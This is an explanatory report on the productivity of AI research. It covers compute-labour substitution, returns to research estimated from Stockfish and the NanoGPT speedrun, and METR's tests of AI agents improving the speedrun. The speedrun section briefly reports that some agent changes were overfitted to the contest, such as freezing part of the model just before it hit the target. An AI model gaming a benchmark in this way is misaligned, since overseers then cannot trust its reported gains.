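The constant γ (gamma) sets the relative importance of computing. The inputs are substitutes if s is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If s is exactly 1, effort is K^γ · L^(1−γ). If both inputs start at 1 and are equally important, and the laboratory increases its number of researchers tenfold without adding computing, effort rises 4.3-fold when s is 2, 3.2-fold when s is 1, and only 1.8-fold when s is 0.5. With s at 0.5, effort could never more than double, however many researchers the laboratory hired.

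To estimate s, Whitfill and Wu examined how laboratories reacted as computing became cheaper relative to researchers. For a laboratory that minimises its costs, the model implies that

log(compute per researcher) = s × log(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

Data on how easily computing can replace researchers come from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Measuring computing in operations gave an elasticity of substitution (s) of 2.58, which would make researchers and computing strong substitutes. Measuring it in experiments the size of the laboratory's largest models gave −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an s of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

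Both results come from the growing share of spending that went to computing. If computing is measured in operations, which became cheaper, laboratories were buying more of it in place of labour. If it is measured in full-size experiments, whose cost rose faster than wages, laboratories were spending more on experiments because they could not do without them.

The data can't show which unit is right, partly because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always one third of the compute used to train a laboratory's models, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI's later estimate implies that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio would affect s only if the true ratio changed over the years.

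This assumption is especially damaging to the second result, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, because it fixes the number of full-size experiments at the same level in every year. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation they fit. The equation accounts for 98 percent of the variation, but much of that close fit follows from how they built the data.

The first result is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated them differently, s fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line, though they describe their findings as qualitatively similar in every check. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a later model of AI labour in research, leaves the roles of computing to future work and notes that experimental compute could be a strong complement to labour.

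The uncertainty affects estimates of past effort less than it affects forecasts. If researchers and computing both triple, effort triples for any value of s, as long as operations are the right unit for computing. The value of s matters much more when one input grows much faster than the other. Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories randomly vary the labour and computing they give research teams and compare the teams' progress. That would be expensive, so they also suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

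## What do projects with good records of effort and results show?

A few open software projects have better records of effort and results than AI companies do, because contributors work in public and anyone can test the program. Two of the best documented are Stockfish, a chess program, and the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

### A chess program

Erdil and colleagues measured Stockfish's progress from 2013 onwards by its Elo rating, which is based on results against other chess programs. A program can also win more games by running on a faster computer, so they converted each gain in rating into the amount of extra computing that would have had the same effect:

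efficiency gain = e^(Elo gain ÷ 143)

By this formula, a version of Stockfish rated 100 points higher is about twice as efficient. They measured research effort in experiments rather than people or hours, using the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the shared platform where contributors check whether a proposed change makes the engine stronger.

Data on the chess program Stockfish can be used to separate crowding (λ) from ideas getting harder to find (β), which is rarely possible elsewhere. In the US economy, research effort and productivity rose so closely together that 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for this purpose. The amount of testing done on Stockfish followed the program's strength much less closely. Erdil and colleagues used 255 measurements of efficiency to find the exponents that made this history most likely. They allowed for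 random variation, and also for sudden jumps because Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020, when it began to evaluate positions with a small neural network.

They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, which gives a return to research, r, of about 0.83. Each doubling of testing would therefore eventually make Stockfish about 1.8 times as efficient. The standard error is 0.15, so an r slightly above 1 is possible. According to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarizes the same work, AI systems doing all the research on their own software with a fixed stock of chips would make ever faster progress only if r is above 1.

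Dividing Stockfish's efficiency growth of 55 percent a year by its testing growth of 23 percent gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the better estimate of 0.83. This overstates r because Stockfish started with many easy improvements still to make, and the division counts those early gains as an effect of growth in testing. With r at 0.83, testing that grows by 23 percent a year can sustain efficiency growth of only 19 percent a year in the long run. Without random variation, the fitted equation implies that efficiency growth averaging 55 percent a year over ten years would start at about 165 percent and fall to about 30 percent.

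Even this estimate has weaknesses. The link between testing and progress is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but when Erdil and colleagues fitted the equation to the first 80 percent of the data, it predicted the rest only slightly better than an equation that ignored testing. Contributors may also run more tests when they have promising ideas, in which case progress partly causes effort. The estimate also depends on how progress is measured. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), using a different set of test games, puts Stockfish's average gain at around 50 Elo a year up to 2026. That is about 42 percent a year by the formula above, compared with 55 percent.

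### Four fields with little data

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years:

- Computer vision, where they used algorithmic efficiency in training programs to recognise images.
- Reinforcement learning, where they used sample efficiency, which rises when a program needs fewer attempts to learn a task.
- SAT solvers, which determine whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once.
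- Linear programming, which finds the best solution to problems such as allocating a budget under fixed limits.

In all four cases, effort is the number of different authors who published on the subject, as counted in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly papers. The table's growth rate for the number of authors is calculated from the doubling time and the simple ratio, with continuous compounding.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Growth of authors per year | r, central estimate | r, 90 percent interval | r, by simple division |
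|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 64% | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 46% | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 | 1.7 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8% | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 | 4.2 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 7% | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 | 1.5 |

These estimates come from a Bayesian method, which starts with a wide range of plausible values and narrows it using the data. Erdil and colleagues initially gave r a 90 percent chance of lying between 0.03 and 37.5. A single growth rate narrowed this range a lot, but one number isn't enough to test whether the equation describes the field. The similarity between the central estimates and the simple ratios doesn't confirm either of them, because in their starting assumptions they treated steady growth as typical and used the simple ratio to set the expected pace of progress.

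SAT solvers have the highest estimate and the only interval entirely above 1, but their data are especially weak. Erdil and colleagues derived the two-year doubling time by combining Moore's law with a paper's statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. Because the number of authors grew slowly, a small error in measuring effort also changes r a lot. If effort grew by 16 percent a year instead of 8, the simple ratio would fall from 4.2 to 2.1.

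Author counts are an especially problematic measure of research effort in computer vision, because researchers there also used more and more computing. If computing per author rose, effort grew faster than the number of authors, and the true r is lower than the table suggests. The threshold of 1 also applies less directly to vision and reinforcement learning, because it concerns the cost of running AI systems, while these series measure the computing or experience needed to train them. Epoch AI gives the chess estimate more weight than the other four.

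Long averages can also hide a slowdown. A 2013 review by Katja Grace found that some programs for mixed-integer programming, a relative of linear programming, had roughly doubled in speed every year. Gurobi, a commercial program for such problems, became only about 40 percent faster over its four annual releases from 2022 to 2025. Without figures for Gurobi's research effort, we can't tell whether its research became less productive or its developers did less of it.

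### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is closer to the work of AI laboratories. Contestants race to train a language model of about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, until it predicts unseen web text with a set accuracy. Everyone uses eight Nvidia H100 chips and the same training text, but contestants can change the model's design and almost everything about how it learns. Each new record builds on the public code of the previous one.

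Training took 45 minutes when the contest began in May 2024. According to *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), better settings and a different way of encoding word positions cut it to 31.4 minutes, and Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, cut it to 24.9. The tenth record was 7.8 minutes. By April 2026, contestants had set 82 records and cut training to less than a minute and a half, a 33-fold improvement.

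Most of this improvement came from research done elsewhere. The first 77 records together made training 31 times as fast, and METR (2026) sorted them by where their main idea came from. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented for the contest a factor of 1.6. Only Muon was an invention among the first 20 records, compared with about a third of the later ones.

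### What a 1 percent improvement costs

In July 2026, METR estimated how much human work the records had taken. It interviewed two leading contributors, who recalled spending 142 hours on six records that made training 9.8 percent faster in total, or about 14 hours for each 1 percent. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, then estimated the hours behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. Its estimates for the six records from the interviews were too low on average, so METR multiplied all of the model's estimates by 1.58. The adjusted estimates come to about 16 hours per 1 percent for the records from the 19th onwards, or $2,400 at an assumed wage of $150 an hour, which METR rounds to $2,500.

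The correction factor alone could plausibly lie between 1.07 and 2.62, which puts the cost at about $1,600 to $3,900. Even this range assumes that the six records are typical and that the AI model's estimates are informative. The estimates for individual records matched the contributors' memories poorly. The model estimated seven hours for a record that one contributor remembered spending 40 hours on, because most of the work was reading and experiments that left little trace in the code.

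The true cost is probably higher than $2,500. One contributor spent around 500 more hours over a year thinking about the contest and discussing ideas. Spread over that person's 18 records, this would add 28 hours to each, more than doubling the average of 24 hours in the interviews. The estimate also leaves out the work behind published papers and the time of people who never set a record. It leaves out computing too, but this matters less, since each of the two contributors used about $3,000 to $4,000 of it across all their records.

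Whether the cost per percent rose over time depends on the starting point. The first 14-fold improvement, up to about the 19th record, took about $50,000 of labour, or roughly $200 for each 1 percent. The next 2.3-fold improvement took about $200,000, which is about 12 times as much per percent. Much of the increase came from contestants running out of ideas to copy. METR estimates that inventing an improvement takes about eight times as many hours per percent as copying one.

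After the 19th record, the work needed for each 1 percent improvement shows no clear rise. METR found that it stayed about the same as the record fell from roughly three minutes to one and a half, which implies a β near 0. The two contributors also said that improvements had not become quicker or slower to find. Their tools and intuition had improved, but fewer good ideas remained.

This is evidence against a steep rise in difficulty, but it covers only one doubling of speed. With β at 0.48, as in chess, the effort needed for a 1 percent improvement would rise by about 40 percent over such a doubling, and the estimates of hours are too rough to rule that out. A β of 0 would also make r infinite, and the record is too short to support that conclusion. METR doubts that the effort needed would stay constant over a wider range.

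### When AI agents are cheaper than people

METR used the cost of human work to judge how well AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, can do research. Its measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which an agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people below that budget and less above it.

Suppose an agent makes training 1 percent faster for its first $500, but needs another $2,750 to gain 0.3 percent more. People would need $2,500 to gain 1 percent and $3,250 to gain 1.3 percent. The two cost curves cross at $3,250, which is the agent's expenditure horizon.

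In this example, the best time to switch from the agent to people is after the first $500, not at the crossing point, because each further dollar buys more improvement when spent on people. The agent would then have saved $2,000 of human labour. Running the agent again would probably not save another $2,000, because agents tend to find only certain kinds of improvement and a second run would find many of the same ones.

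An agent that never achieves more than people for the same money has a horizon of zero. If agents stopped falling behind at large budgets, the curves would never cross and the measure would no longer apply. By many definitions, AI research would then be automated, at least if the same were true of all the other work in developing frontier models.

METR tested six AI models, starting from the 78th record, 85.56 seconds. Each model could spend up to $10,000 over five days on its own running costs and on experiments, with access to 32 H100 chips. Training times vary randomly, and an agent can mistake a lucky run for an improvement, so METR repeated the promising results at least 40 times. It found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no real progress, so their horizon was zero. The other four had horizons from $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest and made training about 1.5 percent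 faster, while GPT-5.5 made it about 1 percent faster.

The speedrun's maintainer judged that only about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's gain and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth adopting. He praised GPT-5.5's faster data loading, but the agents mostly adjusted settings. Some changes were too closely fitted to the contest, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the target.

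The dollar values depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1 percent improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If human improvements cost $10,000 per percent, the agents are much more useful than the main estimate suggests. The $14,400 horizon also exceeds the spending limit, so it apparently relies on extrapolating the agent's curve beyond the spending tested.

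Other details of the test probably understated what the agents could do. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its setup encouraged too many of them. The starting code also included improvements found by AI. METR counted four records set by April 2026 that credited an AI system together with a person. *Aster* (2026) reports that its system, one of those credited, cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds, or 1.6 percent, and that two earlier systems had cut it by 0.9 and 1.3 percent. At $2,500 per percent, Aster's improvement would have cost about $4,000 in human work, but the official record doesn't show how much computing it took.

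Still, an improvement of 1 or 1.5 percent is tiny compared with a 33-fold speed-up that took an estimated $250,000 of human labour. The result applies only to agents working alone, and people using AI tools may achieve much more. The result also dates quickly, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the test did not include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, all newer than the models tested.

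### How far the results apply to frontier AI

Stockfish and the speedrun have fixed goals, and progress toward them is quick and cheap to check. A speedrun contestant can test a change in minutes, though confirming a small gain takes several runs. An AI company may have to spend millions of dollars on training to learn whether a new pretraining method works on its largest models, and much of its research has no single number to improve. AI agents do especially well when progress is easy to check, so speedrun results may overstate their ability to do frontier research. The results are a better guide to tasks such as making a finished model cheaper to run, where companies can also test changes quickly.

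Volunteers' effort is harder to interpret than paid staff's, because volunteers decide when to work and which ideas to spend time on. METR found little progress in the speedrun from January to August 2025 and regular progress from September. If each 1 percent improvement took about the same number of hours throughout, the contestants did less work in the first period. Dates alone would make that look like a fall and recovery in research productivity. The $150 hourly wage is also an assumption, based on a junior AI researcher's salary of $300,000 a year.

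The speedrun's model is tiny by current standards, but some of the contest's discoveries work at a much larger scale. Developers used Muon to train the large language models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* reports that the speedrun's improvements also help a model with 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly less than they help the small one. The contest's founder expects that some of them won't work at larger scales. A contest with a small, fixed model also can't measure the full benefit of methods that help larger models more, such as the Transformer.

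The contest's pace overstates the long-run rate of improvement, even for small models, because contestants began by catching up with existing research. Gundlach estimates that the efficiency of training models like GPT-2 rose by a factor of only about 1.6 a year between 2019 and 2026, with the training data held constant.

The speedrun always used eight chips, but as training became 33 times as fast, those chips could run 33 times as many full experiments in a day. The speedrun is therefore not a clean test of whether AI research can continue without more computing. At frontier laboratories, by contrast, full-size experiments may have become scarcer. This difference may help explain why speedrun improvements did not become clearly more expensive, although one contributor told METR that ideas, not computing, were the bottleneck.

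The contestants also benefited from discoveries by researchers whose computing power was growing. Ideas invented for the contest account for only about a seventh of the total speed-up, measured on a log scale. If computing power stopped growing everywhere, contestants might also have fewer ideas to borrow.

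## Is AI research as a whole more or less productive than research elsewhere?

Research productivity in AI has fallen much faster than in any field that Bloom and colleagues studied, because research effort has grown much faster. But each doubling of effort has come with about one doubling of algorithmic efficiency. That return is higher than in farming or the US economy as a whole, though lower than in computer chips.

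These results describe roughly the years up to 2024, before AI systems did much research themselves. Cunningham and colleagues use growth rates from the same period. Research effort has since become harder to measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 report in which OpenAI said the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but OpenAI did not publish what that cost as a share of its research budget.

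### Growth per unit of effort

Algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grew about threefold a year in this period. The fifth column of the table shows the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the level of research effort, following the method of Bloom and colleagues.

| Year | Research effort | Algorithmic efficiency at start of year | Growth during the year | Growth per unit of effort | Absolute gain per unit of effort |
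|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 200% | 200% | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 200% | 67% | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 200% | 22% | 2 |
| 3 | 27 | 27 | 200% | 7% | 2 |

Growth per unit of effort in AI research falls by two thirds every year, so it halves every 7.6 months. In chip research it took about ten years to halve. Bloom and colleagues found an 18-fold fall in chip research over 43 years. At this rate, AI research would fall as far in about two years and eight months.

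Most of this difference comes from how fast the two fields expanded. Effort in chip research grew by 6.8 percent a year. If effort at AI laboratories had grown at that rate, and each doubling of effort had still doubled efficiency, their research productivity would have fallen by only 6.8 percent a year. But their algorithms would also have improved by only 6.8 percent a year in the long run, so the slower decline in productivity would not have been a better result.

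The last column of the table shows absolute gains, and by that measure productivity doesn't fall. In year 3, 27 units of effort raise efficiency from 27 to 81, a gain of two per unit of effort, the same as in year 0.

### The return to research

The same two growth rates give the return to research, r. Cunningham and colleagues first convert them to continuously compounded rates by taking natural logarithms:

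growth of algorithmic efficiency = ln 3 = 1.10

growth of research effort = ln 3 = 1.10

r = 1.10 ÷ 1.10 = 1

For transistors per chip, r is 35 percent ÷ 6.8 percent, or about 5, and for the US economy it is about 0.3. According to these figures, a tenfold increase in research effort would eventually make AI algorithms 10 times as efficient, chips 100,000 times as dense and the economy about twice as productive.

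The equation behind r becomes unreliable when research effort grows very quickly. If chipmakers had tripled their effort every year, an r of 5 would imply that density eventually grew 243-fold a year. No amount of research could have achieved that, because designing a chip and building a factory take years. Economists have mostly tested these equations on growth of a few percent a year, so applying them to AI is already questionable.

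### Points and hours

Another measure of productivity is capability gains divided by research effort. Suppose for three years the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) of the best model rises by 15 points a year and its time horizon grows fourfold a year, while research effort triples.

| Year | Research effort | ECI points gained | ECI points per unit of effort | Time horizon at start and end | Minutes gained per unit of effort |
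|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 minutes to 1 hour | 45 |
| 2 | 3 | 15 | 5 | 1 hour to 4 hours | 60 |
| 3 | 9 | 15 | 1.7 | 4 hours to 16 hours | 80 |

Research looks almost 90 percent less productive by the third year when measured by the ECI, but 78 percent more productive when measured by the time horizon, even though both columns describe the same models.

The two measures disagree because each additional ECI point multiplies the time horizon by roughly the same factor. If effort triples each year, ECI points gained per unit of effort stay constant only if the yearly gain also triples, from 15 points to 45 and then 135. Minutes gained per unit of effort stay constant if the time horizon itself triples each year, which means doubling every 7.6 months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's time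 horizon doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. The first rate would raise the minutes gained per unit of effort by 9 percent a year, and the second would raise them more than fivefold a year.

Research productivity falls if progress is measured by the ECI itself and rises if it is measured in hours, so an analyst could get either result by choosing the scale. Neither scale is the correct one. On the scale that Cunningham and colleagues use, the exponential of the ECI, the gain per unit of effort in the table would rise about a million-fold every year. Both the ECI and hours also include the effect of larger training runs, so even a clear rise or fall would not show how productive the research had been.

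The next table compares AI with other fields. The rows for the ECI and the time horizon use the growth rates from the example above. Seed research represents farming, and the chess figure is the estimate for the program Stockfish that allows for its uneven growth.

| Field and unit of progress | Growth per unit of effort | Absolute gain per unit of effort | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, algorithmic efficiency | halves every 7.6 months | constant | 1 |
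| AI, ECI | no fixed meaning | halves every 7.6 months | – |
| AI, time horizon | halves every 7.6 months | doubles every 2.4 years | – |
| Computer chips, transistors per chip | halves every 10 years | doubles every 2.5 years | 5 |
| Chess program, computing saved | – | – | 0.8 |
| Soybeans, yield | halves every 9 years | halves every 11 years | 0.2 |
| Corn, yield | halves every 7 years | halves every 8 years | 0.1 |
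| US economy, total factor productivity | halves every 13 years | halves every 18 years | 0.3 |

AI ranks last on the first measure. On absolute gains, it ranks between chips, where gains rose, and the crops and the economy, where they fell. It ranks the same on r, because without crowding, absolute gains and r both depend only on β.

### How firm is the estimate of 1?

An r of exactly 1 comes from two rounded growth rates that happen to be equal. The table shows r recalculated with other published rates of efficiency growth and with slower and faster growth in effort.

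| Growth of algorithmic efficiency per year | r if effort grows 2.5-fold | r if effort grows 3-fold | r if effort grows 4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3-fold (pretraining, rounded) | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3.5-fold (whole development process) | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 10-fold (whole development process) | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

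Every value is at or above the figure for the US economy and well below the main figure for chips. But the values fall on both sides of 1, the threshold for progress to accelerate if AI systems did all the research on their own software.

The growth rates also come from different years. The estimate of threefold efficiency growth covers 2012 to 2023, while the effort figures mostly begin in 2022. If laboratories expanded more slowly in the earlier years, r was higher than 1. This calculation would also understate r if their effort surged recently.

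Counting research outside the leading laboratories could raise r further. If total effort grew by 65 percent a year, as in the earlier invented example, r would be 2.2. But nobody has a good count of everyone whose work contributes to AI.

Other estimates measure research effort by the number of people who publish in an area. Chan and colleagues cite work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the third excludes values below 1. Like other measures of effort, this one can distort the estimates in either direction, depending on who is counted.

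The return to adding researchers alone is also lower than the return to increasing everything a laboratory buys. Bloom and colleagues count dollars, which pay for equipment as well as people. Chan and colleagues use the return to labour alone because they want to know what would happen if AI added researchers but not chips. For example, if r is 1 for all inputs together and labour accounts for a third of research effort, doubling labour alone would eventually raise efficiency by only 26 percent. Dividing by the growth in the number of authors does not isolate this lower return when their computing is also growing.

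### Gains from research and gains from computing

Training compute and algorithmic efficiency grew together throughout the period, so their effects are hard to separate. Chan and colleagues warn that estimates of r may therefore include gains that came from compute rather than from researchers' work, or that were possible only because compute grew. With a fixed stock of chips, r would be lower than the historical estimates.

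How a year's progress is divided between compute and better methods depends on how much an increase in compute is assumed to improve capability. Cunningham and colleagues compare models across Epoch AI's data and find that the ECI rises by about 6.5 points each time compute increases by a factor of e (about 2.7). Newer models usually have both more compute and better methods, so this estimate may include some of the gain from better methods. Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods and found a smaller effect, equivalent to about 4 points on the same scale.

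This difference is enough to change the conclusion. Suppose the ECI rises by 15 points in a year while training compute grows 4.5-fold and research effort triples.

| | 6.5 points per e-fold of compute | 4 points per e-fold of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Points due to compute | 9.8 | 6.0 |
| Points left for better methods | 5.2 | 9.0 |
| Implied growth of algorithmic efficiency | 2.2-fold | 9.5-fold |
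| r | 0.7 | 2.0 |

Ho and colleagues held methods constant, which is the better way to find the effect of compute. But their estimate comes from only three families of models, and the results differed substantially between families.

Some methods help mainly large models, so even a correct division would not be enough to predict what happens when compute stops growing. The efficiency estimates of Gundlach and colleagues give an r of 0.4 for small models and 0.7 to 0.8 for the largest. The difference roughly indicates how much of the measured return depended on building larger models, though it may overstate this if laboratories chose methods to suit the large models they expected to build.

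Chan and colleagues raise a separate problem with existing estimates of r for AI, which use training efficiency. Better methods can reduce the compute needed to train a model or to run it. If a laboratory halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher, it can run twice as many on the same chips. If it halves the compute needed for training, it can train a more capable model, but it is unclear how many extra researchers that is worth. A complete measure would include both kinds of efficiency, but nobody knows whether the return is similar for the compute needed to run models.

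Gundlach and colleagues attribute a threefold yearly fall in running costs to better methods, which would also give an r of 1 if effort tripled. But the same research budget paid for the improvements in training, so counting the two separately understates what it achieved. Prices fell much faster when the effect of cheaper chips is included. Chan and colleagues cite a study that found yearly falls of 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the capability. With effort tripling, these would give an r of between 2 and 6, but that range partly reflects research by chipmakers, whose effort is missing from the calculation.

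Correcting for other omissions would raise estimates of r. Most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, including better ways for models to use tools. A more capable model may also be worth more than any number of weaker ones, just as one brilliant researcher can solve a problem that a thousand mediocre ones cannot.

The consequences of an r above 1 also depend on crowding. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and calculate that if AI did all the research and nothing else limited progress, it would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the growth rate by 2.6, as if they made one another more productive. Most earlier studies found the opposite, that adding researchers makes each one less productive. With λ at 0.5 and the same ratio of λ to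 β, the same calculation gives more than three and a half years.

### Five decades of AI research

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) compares the inputs and outputs of AI research going back about fifty years, rather than estimating algorithmic efficiency. The inputs are the computing power of privately owned computers in the United States and the number of Americans who work as computer scientists or systems analysts. The outputs are AI papers and patents, scores in chess, image recognition and language modelling, and an index that combines 8,858 task-dataset pairs.

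Computing power doubled about every two years, papers and patents about every ten, and the benchmark index every two and a half to three. To relate these, Douglas and Verstyuk use the equation

output = A · K^0.2 · L^0.8

where K is computing power, L is the number of workers and A is a constant that sets the scale. The exponents come from US data on companies that sell research and development, where pay accounts for about 80 percent of the value they produce. If computing power doubles every two years and its exponent is 0.2, it doubles output every ten years, which matches papers and patents. Growth in the workforce would add to this.

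A constant A means that output per unit of combined input has not changed in fifty years. If every paper added equally to the field's knowledge, this would match the case in the first table above where absolute gains per unit of effort are constant and r is 1.

The equation accounts for 66 to 93 percent of the variation, depending on the output. This is fairly impressive, because Douglas and Verstyuk took the exponents from separate data and fitted only the scale. But papers and patents were mostly above the prediction in the early decades and usually below it in the last one, while benchmark performance showed the reverse. Research productivity therefore fell when measured by papers and patents but rose when measured by benchmark performance.

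Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that their input figures may be wrong for recent years, because they assumed that AI research always used the same share of the country's computing power. The revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, rose from the equivalent of 3 percent of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022. If AI's share of computing grew as quickly, the rapid gains on benchmarks would reflect more computing rather than higher productivity.

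The exponent of 0.2 is also doubtful for today's laboratories, which spend much more on computing than on staff. With an exponent of 0.7, computing power that doubles every two years would by itself double output every 2.9 years, which is close to the pace of the benchmark index but much faster than the growth in papers. Douglas and Verstyuk cite studies of individual models as some support for 0.2. In those studies, performance rises with training compute to a power of about 0.05 to 0.15. But they measure the effect of training the same kind of model at a larger size, not how much computing helps researchers find new methods.

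### Computing and talent in image research

Besiroglu and colleagues used individual research projects to estimate the importance of computing. They collected 151 image-recognition models published between 2012 and 2021. Their main estimates use 96 models that identify the subject of a picture and 40 that locate objects in a picture.

They measured each project's progress by comparing its accuracy with that of the baseline models used in other projects at the time. Going from 99 to 99.5 percent accuracy is harder than going from 50 to 50.5, so they used the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A model that raises accuracy from 90 to 95 percent raises this ratio from 9 to 19, which counts as slightly more than doubling the technology.

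To measure researchers' ability, one study trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers. The network used the earlier careers of each paper's authors to predict how often others would cite the paper and how prestigious its journal or conference would be. It explained more than 55 percent of the variation in these outcomes, four to five times as much as common measures such as previous citations. Citations are still an imperfect guide to ability, and famous authors may receive more of them for the same work.

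With both tasks combined, 1 percent more computing was associated with about 0.15 to 0.18 percent faster progress, and 1 percent more research ability with 0.28 to 0.30 percent faster progress. A project that doubled both would progress only 34 to 39 percent faster. These diminishing returns are about as strong as those for testing in Stockfish, where λ was 0.39. The results come from comparing projects with one another, so they may not apply to an expansion of the whole field.

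Besiroglu and colleagues calculate from the ratio of the two effects that a well-run laboratory should spend 29 to 44 percent of its research budget on computing, far more than most US science spends on equipment. The estimates changed little when the researchers dropped up to 5 percent of the models or grouped publication dates differently. However, they counted only the computing used to train the published models, and most research computing at today's laboratories goes to other runs.

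AI research could expand so fast partly because it relies heavily on computing. A company with enough money can sometimes triple its computing in a year, but a country can't triple its supply of scientists that quickly. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that if deep learning made all US research as dependent on computing as image research, the economy's yearly productivity growth would rise from its long-run average of 1.2 percent to between 2.1 and 2.4 percent. In their model, researchers produce more because they have more equipment, and the faster growth then pays for still more equipment. The estimate depends on computing being as useful in medicine or materials science as it was in recognising images, where labelled data were plentiful.

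### The fairest comparison

The fairest comparison is between the returns to research on AI algorithms and on computer chips. The return to research accounts for how fast each field expanded, which growth per unit of effort does not, but it is only useful for comparing fields in which a doubling means something similar.

For an AI developer, twice as much computing from the same money and algorithms that need half as much have nearly the same effect. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI could affect the economy, uses this equivalence. It defines the cost of a unit of useful computing as

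cost = 1 ÷ (hardware efficiency × software efficiency)

and describes research on both with the same type of idea production function, with money invested as the input. Doubling either kind of efficiency halves the cost. Transistor density is only a rough measure of hardware efficiency, but Douglas and Verstyuk note that computing speed per dollar has also doubled about every two years.

Research effort must also be measured the same way for chips and AI. Bloom and colleagues divided chipmakers' spending by wages, while the AI estimate uses quantities of staff and computing. Suppose staff and computing both triple each year, wages rise 10 percent, the price of computing falls 30 percent, and computing makes up two thirds of the budget. Dividing AI spending by wages then gives effort that grows about 2.2-fold a year, and r is 1.4.

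This is still much lower than the figure of about 5 for chips. Even if algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year, r would be 2.9, only slightly above the least favourable estimate for chips, 2.6, which counts only Intel's research. Counting AI research outside the laboratories would narrow the gap further. Chip research probably produced more doublings of useful computing per doubling of effort, but the uncertainty is large.

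One advantage of AI research is that a doubling of software efficiency is useful sooner than a doubling of hardware efficiency. *GATE* points out that better software lets a company get more out of all the chips it already owns, while better hardware helps only when the company buys new ones.

AI research can also be compared with research on other software, where progress likewise reduces the computing needed for a task. Erdil and colleagues estimate r at 0.8 for Stockfish and 1.1 for linear programming, close to the estimate for AI. On this evidence, AI research is unusual mainly in how fast its budget has grown.

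The comparison with crops or the whole economy is much weaker. A country that doubled its total factor productivity would produce twice as much with the same workers and equipment. The algorithmic efficiency of language models rose between 76-fold and 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023, depending on the estimate, but this had no comparable effect on any country's output.

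## Has AI made AI research more productive since 2025?

AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic, the company for which outside evidence is most detailed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, mainly because of AI. But Anthropic's research effort has also grown very quickly. Each unit of effort probably yields less progress than it did a year earlier, though it would yield much less without AI.

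### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's list of what the company shared, reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

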